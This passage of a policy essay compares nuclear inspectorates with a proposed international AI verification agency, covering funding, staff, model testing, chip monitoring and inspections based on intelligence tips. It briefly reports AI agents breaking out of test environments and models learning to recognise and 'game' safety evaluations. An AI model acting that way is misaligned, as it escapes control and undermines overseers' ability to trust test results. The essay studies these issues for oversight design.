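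American officials may also use evaluations to decide which companies can sell which models. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues that neither banning Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests, and the title lists Remler's preferred steps in order. This is a reasonable national policy, but it becomes awkward for an international body if its tests come from a government that will use the same tests to restrict a competitor.

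A body that relied on Chinese tools would have the same problems in reverse. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a Chinese test of harmful content would probably penalise answers that an American test counts as honest. Beijing would have an interest in directing inspectors to the American agents that broke out of test environments in 2026, and in releasing evidence when American companies were seeking customers abroad. Chinese testers would have little access to the strongest American models, so they would have to judge them through ordinary accounts or spying. Chinese measures also make the overall gap look smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Expressing the gap as a percentage of a score or as a lag in months can give readers opposite impressions,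 even when both figures are accurate.

### Copying tests and keeping them current

Because AI tests are software, an AI agency can easily copy them, read all the code, and ask a second institute to run them again, an advantage that nuclear inspectors never had. CAISI made a small check of this kind when it reproduced DeepSeek's own result on one science benchmark to confirm that it had set up the model correctly.

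Outsiders can check only some of this work. Once Moonshot had published K3's weights, any well-equipped laboratory could repeat the British and American tests on it. Only a few institutions could repeat the American half of the comparison, because it used unnamed models with their safeguards removed. CAISI also kept its own software engineering test, PortBench, private, and V4 did worse on it than on most of the other tests. Keeping the questions private stops developers from training on the answers, but it also stops them from showing that a question was unfair.

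Good tests are also hard to write, and few people can write them. OpenAI developed one of the science benchmarks on which CAISI compared OpenAI's models with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's V4 did better on it than Anthropic's Opus 4.6, so there is no sign that OpenAI rigged it, but the choice shows that the expertise is in the companies being tested. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An AI agency would have to hire or borrow specialists from the same small group, as the IAEA borrows its experts.

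Models are also learning to recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being evaluated to noticing nearly as often as American models. While reasoning about one scenario, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, an old scenario can become useless even if nobody has leaked it.

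An enrichment monitor can work for years because uranium does not change, but tests of AI models can quickly become outdated. On CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks, every model in the V4 comparison scored at least 90 per cent, so the tests barely distinguished strong models from weaker ones. The K3 hacking results became outdated even faster. In October Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. An agency still relying on the July assessment three months later would have had no information about Moonshot's newest model.

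## Rules and designs that reduce dependence

An AI agency with its own testers and computers could have examined Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as Moonshot published the weights, without waiting for the British and American institutes. To have these, it would first need funding that no single government could withhold.

### Money, staff and laboratories

Compulsory dues, the usual remedy for reliance on donors, did not prevent the IAEA's cash crisis in 2026, because the two largest contributors paid late and the penalty for late payment was slight. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions and provides for an organisation in Vienna to monitor the ban, has the same weakness. Under the treaty text (CTBTO, 2023), members pay on the United Nations scale, and a member loses its vote only when it owes two full years' dues. An AI treaty could shorten that to six months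 and require members to fill a reserve before the agency opens.

A share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate for Iraq, so it did not need dues from member states. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a levy on sales of AI chips. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, so the levy would be simple to collect, but the governments of the countries where they operate could stop it.

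In their draft agreement on superintelligence, Scher and colleagues propose a riskier way to fund the agency. Only members of the executive council, at first the United States and China, would pay dues, and the council would adopt the budget by consensus. Either country could cut off the agency's income by refusing to pay or to approve the budget.

A testing body the size of Britain's institute would cost around $80 million a year, half of what IAEA safeguards received from the regular budget in 2022. Recruiting specialists would be harder than funding the body, because AI companies pay them far more than international organisations do.

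UNMOVIC employed its own inspectors, after the use of experts lent by governments had helped to discredit its predecessor, UNSCOM. The test-ban treaty takes a cheaper approach, letting governments nominate inspectors but barring nationals of the accusing and accused states from the team that visits a site. That is practical in seismology, where many countries have good specialists. In AI, if the United States accused a Chinese company, the rule would exclude Americans and Chinese, and with them much of the world's expertise on the strongest models. The agency would have to train Britons, Canadians, Indians and others in advance. Scher and colleagues instead propose that auditors supplied by the United States and China work inside high-risk organisations. UNSCOM's experience suggests that other countries would soon suspect those auditors of spying.

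Some reliance on member states is deliberate, however. NTI's report, written by Russian and American specialists, advised the IAEA to seek help from experts backed by the five nuclear-weapon states on questions that go beyond peaceful nuclear work, because the agency must not spread knowledge of weapons. An AI agency that tested whether models could help someone make a biological weapon would have the same reason to limit some of the work to a few outside specialists.

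With its own laboratory, like the IAEA's at Seibersdorf, the agency could run open-weight models and keep test questions that no developer has seen. It could repeat a random selection of national institutes' tests rather than all of them, since no institute would know in advance which of its results the agency would check. But the laboratory would be of little use for testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers.

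The agency could also ask several suppliers to do the same work, much as the IAEA sends duplicate swipe samples to laboratories in different countries. An American, a British and a Chinese institute could each run the same private test on one model, and the agency could investigate any large difference in their results. Each extra institute that sees the test questions makes a leak more likely, so the agency would have to write new questions more often.

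Individuals may be the most useful additional source of leads. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the NPT or the IAEA's safeguards protects informants from their own governments. Their draft would let people report violations anonymously, make contracts that forbid such reports unenforceable, and oblige member states to offer asylum to informants and their families. An engineer could then go straight to the agency without a foreign intelligence service having to find them first. But informants can be mistaken or malicious, and a hostile intelligence service could send one.

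### The test-ban organisation's sensors

The test-ban organisation depends much less on leads, because it can detect explosions itself. A nuclear explosion sends waves through rock, water and air, and may release radioactive particles and gases. Instruments can pick up all of these from far away. The organisation's planned network has 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories (CTBTO, 2025). It had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by November 2025, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*. The network has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, Rudaw reports, and Baker found no known major failure.

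The network depends on governments because the host states own and operate the stations, but its design means they would gain little by interfering. Stations in many countries can record the same large explosion, so a state that tampered with its own data would still have to explain its neighbours' records. All members receive all the raw and processed data and can ask for the organisation's methods for analysing them. A Russian or Iranian seismologist can therefore repeat the analysis, which nobody outside the IAEA can do with a safeguards file.

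Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state that pays for monitoring stations may deduct the cost from its dues, up to half of what it owes in a year. Because this help counts toward what the state already owes, the state has less claim to gratitude. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty from the American point of view, explains that the deduction keeps the United States from paying more than its fair share.

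The organisation's staff report what the instruments recorded but may not say whether a country has broken the ban. Governments judge that for themselves. Suppliers therefore cannot influence a staff verdict, but a government without good seismologists must rely on an ally's reading of the data.

The drawback in late 2025 was that governments that doubted an American accusation of nuclear testing could look at the data themselves, but had no neutral inspectorate to ask for a finding. AM 920 The Answer's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* reports that President Trump accused Russia and China of carrying out nuclear tests, although both say they observe a moratorium. The test ban organisation's network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more, according to the Namibian Broadcasting Corporation, so it might miss a much smaller test. Robert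 Floyd, who heads the organisation, has acknowledged that it needs to do more to build confidence that it would detect any test.

Voluntary support has also gradually returned. The organisation's members froze its budget for 2026 and 2027 without allowing for inflation, and CTBTO (2026) calls such support "increasingly critical". According to CTBTO (2025), France has lent the organisation a new detector for radioactive xenon, and Canada has promised radiation imagers and money for temporary staff.

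The IAEA, the test-ban organisation and the draft AI agreement share out power over an inspectorate in different ways.

| | IAEA | Test-ban organisation | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays compulsory dues | All members | All members | The executive council, at first the United States and China |
| Which governments receive all the information | None | All members | The United States and China |
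| Who judges compliance | The Secretariat reports and the Board decides | Member states | The executive council |
| Who approves a contested inspection | The Director General requests it, and the Board can insist | At least 30 of 51 council members | Every member of the executive council |

### Public evidence on data centres

Training an AI model sends out no wave that a distant station could recognise, but it uses a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which becomes heat. Some of the evidence that Scher and colleagues would use to find chips is public or for sale, so an agency could collect it without asking a government.

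Public evidence works best for the largest sites. An Nvidia H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit of measurement, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A site that size has an electrical substation and rows of cooling equipment, which commercial satellite images can show. Planning documents and electricity contracts may confirm its size. Both the accused country and members without an intelligence service can examine the same images.

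The evidence is much weaker for a small, secret operation. An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. For 1,000 chips running at full speed, the time needed to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations is:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 1 million seconds, or about 12 days

These 1,000 chips draw 0.7 megawatts, less than many factories use. No satellite image would distinguish the building from an ordinary air-conditioned warehouse. Even at a very large site, an image cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

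An agency could make public evidence more useful by requiring members to declare their large data centres and publishing the list with dated images, so that an unlisted site would stand out. Baker thinks concerns about secrecy are manageable, because nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But a country that fears attack may not want to publish the locations of its data centres. Iran declared its enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began.

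### Chip checks that two rivals build together

Inspectors would probably need mechanisms built into advanced chips to learn what the chips are doing. Baker considers such mechanisms, drawing on a proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. In Shavit's scheme, a chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training, and the developer keeps records of the run. An inspector later collects the fingerprints, repeats a small part of the training from the records, and compares the results. An inspector who does this on computers that both sides trust can check the size of the run without taking the model away.

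The same mechanism could create a new kind of dependence. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so Chinese officials would suspect that an American monitor contained a way to spy on them or switch the chips off. American officials would have the same suspicions about a Chinese monitor. Building the monitor together could ease both countries' fears. Their engineers would agree on the design and publish the software, and each side would take apart a random sample of the finished devices. If somebody had altered 10 devices out of 1,000, dismantling 100 at random would give about a 65 per cent chance of picking at least one of them, though the engineers would still have to recognise the alteration.

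Rivals have worked together on verification tools before. The enrichment monitor that the IAEA used at Natanz was first developed for an agreement between the United States and Russia. The test-ban treaty commits its members to the fullest possible exchange of verification technology, but the United States does not read this as requiring it to hand over anything sensitive. That exception would be a bigger obstacle in AI, where the most useful knowledge, such as how to find weaknesses in a chip's security, is also the most sensitive.

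Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the agency's technical body would develop the monitoring mechanisms. They do not trust existing technology to monitor chips remotely, because chip owners could probably bypass it. Until something better exists, they would keep inspectors on site or have the owners switch the chips off. Baker recommends starting work before governments want a treaty, by developing inspection methods that protect users' secrets and setting up a small system that can grow. The strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones.

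### Secret intelligence as grounds for an inspection

The test-ban treaty also allows a state to request an inspection based on data from the treaty's monitoring network, on technical information that a state has lawfully collected, or on both. During negotiations in the 1990s, some diplomats opposed inspections based on "national technical means", a government's own satellites and other collection systems. According to the American analysis, they expected the states with the best equipment to use it in a discriminatory way. The United States insisted on allowing such inspections.

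A state that requests an inspection of another state must submit "all data upon which the request is based". The Director-General passes the request to the accused state within six hours, and that state has 72 hours to answer the Director-General's questions. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of receiving the request, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of its receipt. Some negotiators wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop them. Others wanted the Council to approve each one, and some of these wanted to require a two-thirds majority. The negotiators agreed that an inspection would need the votes of 30 of the Council's 51 members.

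If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, or suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the Council. The IAEA has no comparable penalty for a government that supplies bad information.

An AI agency could copy most of this, but the rule on evidence would need changing. The American analysis lists satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations as examples of national technical means, but not informants. Evidence of a secret training run would probably come from an informant or hacked files, so a rule limited to technical collection might exclude the best leads.

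A government that supplies intelligence may also want something in return. UNMOVIC accepted tips and gave none back. Scher and colleagues propose nearly the opposite. Their agency would have to pass everything it received or produced, unfiltered, to the United States and China, because they think neither power would trust the agreement unless it could check the other for itself. They are probably right, and the exchange is fair between the two powers, but it is less fair to a third country, whose declarations and inspection results would go to two foreign governments that may already be spying on it. The test-ban organisation avoids favouritism by giving its data to everyone, but seismic records are far less sensitive than an inspector's notes from a data centre.

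### A legal duty to give access

Tips are of little use if inspectors cannot follow them up. The test-ban treaty obliges members to permit inspections and help inspectors establish the facts, while letting members protect unrelated secrets. It also lets a state take account of constitutional limits on searches and property rights. In the American reading, a state does not necessarily break the treaty if those limits delay access or keep inspectors out of certain places. This exception would matter more in AI, because private companies own most AI data centres and could often rely on such limits. An AI treaty would have to make members pass laws that oblige developers to admit inspectors, as the EU's AI Act does for models on the European market. It would also have to exempt inspectors from export controls, because an order like the American one of June 2026 could otherwise keep foreign staff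 away from a model.

The draft by Scher and colleagues requires access within 24 hours, and officials could search vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. But every member of the executive council must first agree to the inspection. The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, could each veto an inspection of its own territory.

No government has used the test-ban treaty's inspection procedure, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by all 44 states on a list, so any one of them can block it, and nine ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. The treaty's organisation can only practise inspections, and it scheduled a large exercise in Namibia for October and November 2026. An AI agreement that required ratification by every country with advanced chips could be delayed as long, though one that took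 effect without the United States or China would leave little to inspect.

### What the accused may see

NTI's specialists proposed that the IAEA base its conclusions only on its own activities, and an AI agency could adopt the same rule. It could then cite chips its inspectors had counted, records they had copied, people they had interviewed, or a model they had tested. The drawback is that the agency would sometimes know of a violation it could not report. If a state refused access, the agency could report only the refusal.

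NTI's participants also wanted the IAEA to explain to members how it corroborates outside information, and some suggested a standard procedure for receiving it. An AI agency could record when each tip arrived, when the supplier says it learned the facts, and whether the supplier got them from another government. A supplier could lie, but it would lose credibility if the truth came out.

Giving accused states a right to see the evidence against them is much more contentious. In the dispute over the laptop documents, Iran needed copies to answer properly, but copies might have helped it find the source. Carnegie and Carson also found that governments share more when an inspectorate protects secrets well, so a general right to see the evidence would probably reduce tips.

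The test-ban treaty can require a government to disclose all the data on which it bases an inspection request, partly because of the kind of evidence the treaty expects. A seismic record reveals little about how a government obtained it, whereas an account of a meeting that only four engineers attended could put all four in danger. The accuser can also withhold information that the request does not rely on. For example, it could submit a satellite image without mentioning the informant who told it where to point the camera.

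The best compromise is probably to base what the accused sees on how the agency uses the evidence. If inspectors use a tip only to choose a building to visit, the accused needs to know the place, the dates and the alleged activity. If the agency wants to cite a document in a finding, it should give the accused a copy, or leave the document out if the supplier refuses.

Under this rule, the IAEA's 2011 annex on Iran would have lost most of its detail. The strongest findings of 2015 and the uranium in the later swipe samples would still have counted. But between 2005 and 2015 the agency would have told its members much less about weapons work that probably took place.

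An independent reviewer might help when a supplier will not release documents. Several of NTI's participants proposed a "safeguards auditor" to give the IAEA feedback on its work. A reviewer with clearance to read the intelligence could go further and raise the accused's objections with the supplier, for example by asking why a letter had no seal. The accused would still have to trust the reviewer about evidence it could not see itself.

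### A tip about a hidden training run

Suppose state A tells an AI agency that state B is secretly training a model in a warehouse with 5,000 chips like the H100. The run will take 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. If the chips work at half their top speed, the run will last about seven weeks.

Without these rules, A learns of the run in its first week but waits until the fifth, just before a council meeting, to tell the agency. Its officials show the agency's director some slides but do not let the agency keep them. Several of the agency's analysts are on loan from A, and one of them helped prepare the slides. The agency asks B about the warehouse but cannot show it the evidence, and B calls the accusation a fabrication. A newspaper then publishes the slides. Council members vote with their allies, and B refuses to admit inspectors whom it regards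 as A's spies. By then the run has finished, so B has its model if it is guilty. If it is innocent, it has had no good way to prove it, and A faces no penalty for the mistake.

With the rules in place, A still chooses when to speak, but the agency records that A had already known for four weeks. Agency staff, paid from its own budget and none of them from A or B, buy satellite images and ask chip sellers for their records. They also ask state C, a rival of A, what it knows and where it learned it. On the first day they give B the address, the dates and the alleged number of chips, but not A's source. B has 72 hours to reply. The council votes on the fourth day, and neither A nor B can block an inspection.

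The team arrives on the sixth day, near the end of the run. Eight chips usually share a server, so B would have had to remove about 625 servers in less than a week without anyone noticing the lorries. Even if B had emptied the warehouse, the power supply and cooling would remain. If the chips are there, the inspectors collect the fingerprints, repeat part of the training and report what they found. They do not need A's slides, and B can challenge their measurements. If the building holds an ordinary computing service, the agency reports that too, and the council can consider whether A abused the procedure.

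B might also refuse access. The agency would then report that B had broken its duty to admit inspectors, without claiming that the training run took place. The council could impose penalties for the refusal, but B might accept them to keep its model.

The rules would help least if A waited until the eighth week. By then B could have copied the weights onto a few storage drives and put the chips to ordinary work. If B had not replaced the chips, inspectors might still find the fingerprints and prove that the run had happened. They would have little chance of finding every copy of the model. A might have stayed silent to protect a source or to steal the model first, and none of these rules could have made it speak sooner.
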